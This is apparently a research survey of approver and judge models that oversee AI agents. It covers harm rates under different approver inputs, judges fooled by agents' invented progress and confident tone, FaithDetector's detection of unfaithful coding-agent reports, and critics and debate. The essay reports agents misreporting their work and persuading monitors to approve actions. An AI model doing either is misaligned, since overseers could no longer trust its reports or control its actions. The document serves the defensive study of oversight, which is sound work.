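The table shows how one approver model performed with different inputs. The full dialogue includes the user's task and the earlier interaction, with shortened tool outputs.

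| Approver's input | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver couldn't see the effects, reading the dialogue helped it prevent more harm but also led it to block more of the safe twins. When it could see the effects, it made few errors of either kind. It did slightly worse when it also read the dialogue, with harm in eight tasks instead of one. Each condition ran only once, so that difference needs confirmation, but it fits Anthropic's finding that more text can make an approver worse.

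Asking a model to predict the effects did not work nearly as well. The predictions reduced harm to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, just as it had with the dialogue alone. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. An agent's own forecast would presumably leave the same uncertainty, and it would also come from an agent trying to get its command approved.

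Wu and colleagues also ran Claude Code's auto mode on these tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna in place of Anthropic's approver model. Harm occurred in 62.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 71.6% with no approver. When CAPER handled approvals inside Claude Code, with the same agent and approver model, the rate fell to 6.9%. Because the approver model was replaced, the comparison tests auto mode's design rather than the product Anthropic's customers use. The tasks also favour CAPER, because all the harm is hidden where an approver that reads only commands cannot see it. Wu and colleagues left out Codex because most of these commands stay inside its sandbox and would never have reached its reviewer.

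Observed effects do not give the approver all the information it needs. The remote branches in the running example are on a shared server, and CAPER cannot undo a deletion there, so it would have to block the connection during the trial run. Its report would show that the command tried to contact the server, but not whose work the deletion would destroy. The approver would still need the list of branches, a check for unmerged work and evidence of what the user meant by "old".

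## Can an approver read the agent's reasons without being led by them?

Hiding the agent's words from the approver also hides the agent's admissions and its account of where a name or value came from. Several remedies therefore let the approver read the text but try to limit its influence. The weakest only change the approver's instructions, while stronger ones make the approver check the text or read an opposing argument.

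### Warnings and rubrics

*Gaming the Judge* warned judges to base their verdicts on the actions and screenshots, and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly. The table shows how much invented progress raised the false approval rate, in percentage points, with and without the warning.

| Judge | Without warning | With warning |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.5 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 27 | 18 |
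| Pixtral 12B | 36 | 32 |

The warning removed more than half of the rise for the two most robust judges but only about a ninth of it for Pixtral. A judge that reads screenshots poorly may have little other evidence to use when told to distrust the text.

The researchers also tried a rubric, in which the judge first listed the key points of the user's task and then checked the run against them. A list made from the task alone should make it harder for the agent to redefine the task, but the rubric helped less consistently than the warning when the agent invented progress. With either remedy, several judges' false approval rates still rose by ten percentage points or more. A judge using a rubric can still tick off a point because the agent claims to have done it.

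Telling a judge to be suspicious can make its judgments worse. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had judges decide whether programs written by other models were correct. They told the judges, among other things, to treat the author's defence as biased and to work through an example themselves. Removing these instructions raised a 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge's macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for correct and incorrect programs) by about 8 points. The instructions had led it to reject correct programs. In one case it rejected a program for a bug that the preceding line of code prevented, although both the author and a critic had found the program correct.

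The same change made little difference to a larger Qwen judge, but it lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores by 2 to 7 points, partly because that model produced more unusable answers. A developer therefore has to test a warning on the model that will receive it.

### More votes and longer reasoning

Another remedy is to use more computation for each verdict. *Gaming the Judge* tested this by taking a majority vote over repeated judgments and by letting a judge reason for longer. The published increases appear to be relative, because the 93% for GPT-4o matches its known relative increase, not its increase in percentage points.

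| Judge and method | Rewriting | Relative rise in false approvals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from 4 to 32 votes | Confident tone | 23% → 15% |
| GPT-4o, from 4 to 32 votes | Invented progress | 93% → 84% |
| Pixtral 12B, from 4 to 32 votes | Confident tone | 46% → 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens of reasoning | Confident tone | 23% → 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens of reasoning | Invented progress | 36% → 22% |

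Assuming GPT-4o's false approval rate on the original text stays at 29.2%, using eight times as many votes reduces the effect of invented progress from about 27 percentage points to about 25. The warning reduced it more, with almost no extra computation. Longer reasoning helped Claude more, but against a confident tone the benefit was greatest at 4,000 tokens and smaller with larger budgets.

As with panels of judges, voting cannot correct a bias that every vote shares. Suppose a judge wrongly approves a run 40% of the time. A majority of 31 independent votes from that judge will wrongly approve it only about 13% of the time. But if a misleading account raises the judge's error rate to 60%, the majority will wrongly approve the run about 87% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single vote.

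### Greater strictness or better discrimination?

Strongly warning judges or removing the reasoning altogether reduced flip rates by up to 30% to 40% in relative terms, but the share of real successes that judges recognised also fell by 10 to 20 percentage points. The judges with the fewest false approvals under manipulation recognised the fewest real successes. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these measures mostly make judges stricter without helping them tell real progress from invented progress.

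The difference between the two approval rates, used so far as the measure of discrimination, cannot fully test this conclusion because it can change with strictness alone. Signal detection theory offers a measure that separates the two. Imagine that the judge gives each run a score for how successful it looks and approves every run above a threshold. The scores of real successes and of failures form two bell curves of equal width. A stricter judge has a higher threshold, while a more discerning judge has curves that lie further apart. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is

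d′ = z(share of successes approved) − z(share of failures approved)

where z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. The first two rows of the table use GPT-4o's published rates, and the other two describe invented remedies.

| Condition | Successes approved | Failures approved | Difference | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, original reasoning | 91.6% | 29.2% | 62 points | 1.93 |
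| GPT-4o, invented progress in failed runs | 91.6% | 56.5% | 35 points | 1.21 |
| Remedy A | 83% | 40% | 43 points | 1.21 |
| Remedy B | 91% | 40% | 51 points | 1.59 |

Both remedies stop the same number of failed runs. Remedy A only raises the threshold, yet the difference between the approval rates grows by 8 points. With Remedy B, the judge still approves nearly all the successful runs, so d′ rises, which means the judge has become better at telling successful runs from failed ones.

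By this measure, a warning is useful only if it makes the approver miss few additional real successes. If the warning left GPT-4o's false approval rate on the original text unchanged, the total rate under invented progress would be about 47%. GPT-4o could also reach 47% with a higher approval threshold and still recognise about 87% of real successes, so a warning that lowered recognition by more than about 4 points would be worse than raising the threshold. The acceptable loss would be larger if the warning also reduced false approvals on the original text, which seems likely. Even so, the reported losses of 10 to 20 points are hard to reconcile with a large improvement in telling real successes from failures.

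### Checking claims against the records

A checker can instead compare what the agent wrote with what it did. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this for coding agents' reports. It runs on GPT-6 Astra and receives a complete report, along with the record of the session only up to that point.

FaithDetector first picks out the claims that a record could support or contradict. In one report, the agent said that a new list of entries had infinite scroll, where more entries load as the user moves down the page. FaithDetector then searched for the matching evidence and found the code the agent had saved. That code fetched more entries only when the user pressed a button, so FaithDetector marked the claim as unfaithful. Each judgment comes with an excerpt and a reason, so a reviewer can look at the evidence directly.

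The comparison has to cover the scope and version of the evidence as well as its existence. Yang and colleagues' earlier cases show why. In one, a user wanted an error message to appear on a particular card in an app, but the agent edited a similar list on the settings page and reported that the message would show in the card. In another, the agent raised a service's default limit from 100 to 20,000 results and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested 100. Both edits were real, so a checker that only looked for an edit would have accepted the reports.

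FaithDetector achieved a macro-F1 of 93.06% on 2,356 claims from 409 reports, compared with 80.42% for the baseline. In the baseline, the same model could search the same records but received only a one-sentence request to find unfaithful claims. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement is 9.7 to 15.5 points.

| Checker | Unfaithful claims missed | Faithful claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence request | 40.3% | 4.2% |
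| FaithDetector | 13.0% | 2.2% |

The published rates imply that misses fell from about 195 claims to 63 and false alarms from about 78 to 42. Because both kinds of error fell, greater strictness cannot explain the improvement. In one of the remaining false alarms, FaithDetector flagged a report that an installation command had created a file, because nobody had checked afterwards that the file existed. But the file had not existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file.

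All the reports came from SWE-chat, a collection that covers only public projects. They described work already done, whereas an approver reads many statements about what a command will do. The checker was a very strong model, and a small, fast approver might do much worse. Yang and colleagues compared two complete procedures, so the improvement may not come from the guidance alone, and they warn that their labels could contain some of the same errors as the detector's output.

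An approver would also need the tool outputs to make these comparisons, and Claude Code's approver does not receive them. Even a perfect check of the agent's claims would not show whether to allow an action, because an agent can miscount the files it created and still propose a harmless command, or accurately describe a forbidden one.

### Claims that no record can settle

FaithDetector's score covers only claims that could be checked against the records. Yang and colleagues also studied disputed claims separately, and could not resolve 56 of 395 because the records did not show the state of the work. Better logging would settle some such claims, but three kinds that matter for approval would remain unresolved.

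The first concerns what the user meant. A record can show that the user wrote "clean up old branches", and it can disprove an agent's claim to an explicit permission that the user never gave. But if the agent claims that the user also meant the remote branches, the user's words neither rule this out nor confirm it, and only the user can answer the question.

An approver also can't verify claims about future effects from a log, because a log records only the past. If the agent says that nobody will need the branches again, the approver can check when someone last worked on them, but that date is only evidence for the prediction. A trial run in isolation, such as CAPER's, can show only some of the predicted effects.

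An approver cannot confirm from a log that an action had no side effects, because the log covers only the places that somebody chose to record, and the action could have reached others. Comparing all files before and after a command can show that it changed nothing else on that disk, but not whether it sent a message to another machine.

An approver can ask whether the action would still be acceptable without such claims. If the deletion is acceptable only because the user supposedly meant the remote branches, the approver should refuse it or ask the user.

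### A second model that argues against the action

A critic can give the approver a reason to doubt the agent's account. Researchers have compared debate, in which two models argue before a judge, with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. Consultancy resembles an agent submitting an action with a rationale. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a finding by Khan and colleagues (2024) that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

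Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* that debate worked better than consultancy on every task when the consultant had to argue for a randomly assigned answer. Debate had mixed results compared with a judge that answered without help, except when the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

The newest results are mixed as well. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked judges about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge answered, then read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and the consultant.

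| Judge | Method | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% → 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.8% → 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 92.9% → 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 91.8% → 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 86.4% → 84.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Debate | 72.3% → 47.5% |

Only Claude's fall under consultancy, GPT-5.2's rise and Gemma's fall were statistically significant. In a related experiment that gave judges true or false beliefs beforehand, panels of seven did no better than panels of three. People gained more from debate, improving from 41.3% to 57.6%, but nothing from consultancy.

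Carro and colleagues assigned their debaters opposite sides, so one always had to defend a falsehood. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, a strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, another copy of that model critiqued the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. The critic could agree with the answer, which is closer to what a developer would want in an approval system.

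The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage of all cases in which the judge passed a wrong answer. The second is the percentage in which it refused a correct one.

| Author and critic / judge | Answer alone | Answer and author's defence | Answer and one critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5, puzzles | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 |
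| Qwen3.5 122B / 35B, programs | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 |
| gpt-oss 120B / 20B, programs | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B, programs | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 |

In the first three pairings, the judges made far fewer errors with a critique than with the author's defence, but in the other two the critic made no reliable difference. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its objections. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. In one case, the critic pointed out that a program failed for an input of zero, and the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the program did not contain.

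One critique was enough, since adding rebuttals changed almost no verdicts. On the Opus puzzles, rebuttals also roughly doubled the estimated cost per task, from $0.76 to $1.55. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge with the 122-billion version, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank from 14 points to about 3, because the stronger judge found more of the errors itself. These results are tentative because there were only five pairings.

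A critic can also help during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using rewards from a weaker judge. Without a critic, rewards rose while accuracy eventually fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%.

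The critic also learned to persuade. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited critiques to 50–150 words. A critic that always wins makes an approver refuse everything, so the critic's text needs the same checks as the agent's.

### The case for reading the agent's defence

The Opus puzzles give the best evidence for letting an approver read explanations, but also a reason for caution. When the judge saw only the answers, it wrongly refused 25 of 119 and wrongly approved 19. When it also read the author's defence of each answer, it wrongly refused 3 and wrongly approved 33. Reading the defences therefore led to 22 fewer false refusals but 14 more false approvals. That is worthwhile only if a false approval does less than about 1.6 times as much harm as a false refusal, and for an irreversible command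 it usually does far more.

The defence still helped the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones. The judge's d′ was about 0.6 with the answer alone, 1.2 with the defence and 2.2 with the critique, although the last two figures are rough because they depend on very few refusals. In principle, an approver could read the defence and raise its threshold to offset the added leniency. On the bell-curve model, a judge that did this and passed no more wrong answers than it did with the answer alone would approve about 83% of correct answers, up from 65%. This estimate assumes that a developer can adjust the judge's strictness that precisely.

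Explanations probably helped here because the puzzles were too hard for the judge, which solved only 29% of them on its own. Checking a proposed rule against examples is easier than discovering the rule. Similarly, an agent can tell an approver which of several hundred log entries shows that a branch is merged. However, the models that wrote these answers had not been trained to win the judge's approval. An agent trained to do so might defend its actions with less information and more persuasion.

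### Conditions for explanation-based approval

An approver could use the agent's reasons without being led by them if it treated each reason as a pointer to evidence. For example, if the agent writes that a branch is safe to delete because a command listed it as merged, the approver reads that command's output. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a protocol of this kind, in which a claim is accepted only on the basis of the checks it passes, and each check has a bounded chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is 10% and a false claim has to pass two independent checks, at most 1% of false claims get through, however well the model argues. That limit may not hold if both checks rely on the same faulty log, because they are then not independent.

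Yang and colleagues propose a matching format for reports, in which each claim would be listed with the version it concerns, the conditions of the check, the supporting record and what remains unverified. They have not tested whether such reports improve anyone's decisions. FaithDetector's results support the checking part of the proposal for finished work.

To stop the agent from choosing which facts to support, the operator would fix the required disclosures in advance for each type of action. Before a deletion, the agent might have to state where the data is, how it selected the data, whether the data includes unmerged work and whether anyone can restore it. If an entry were missing, the approver would refuse or ask a question. This is still a proposal for approvers, and the closest test is the one on clinical notes, where judges did better with a list of facts to look for but still missed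 most omissions.

The approver could also log a verdict on the action before it reads the agent's rationale, based on the user's instruction, the command and the record. After reading the rationale, it could change a refusal to an approval only by citing a record it had overlooked. It could still change an approval to a refusal if the rationale contained an admission.

Carro and colleagues' experiment is the nearest test of this order, and it suggests that recording a first answer is not enough protection. Claude Sonnet 4 answered first, and the consultant still lowered its accuracy by 8 points. The experiment had no group that skipped the first answer, so it can't show whether answering first reduced the loss, and its judges did not have to cite a record to change their answers. Recording a first verdict would at least let the operator count how often the approver reverses a refusal after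 reading the rationale, and examine those cases.

The remaining condition is to run the fixed-action test regularly. Researchers have used it to measure judges, and Yang and colleagues have proposed, but not yet tried, a version for evaluating agents. An evaluator would compare three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one that hedges too much. The score for the work should be the same in all three cases, while a separate score for the report should be highest for the faithful one. The hedged report matters because a checker that only penalises false claims would reward an agent for claiming nothing.

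The test needs a fairly large sample, because even if none of 100 refusals is reversed, the true flip rate could still be as high as about 3%. The operator should repeat it after every change of model or instructions, since the same change in wording improved one of Elasky and colleagues' judges and made another worse. A fixed set of test accounts would also miss some arguments that an agent tailors to a particular action, as the code-review experiments showed.
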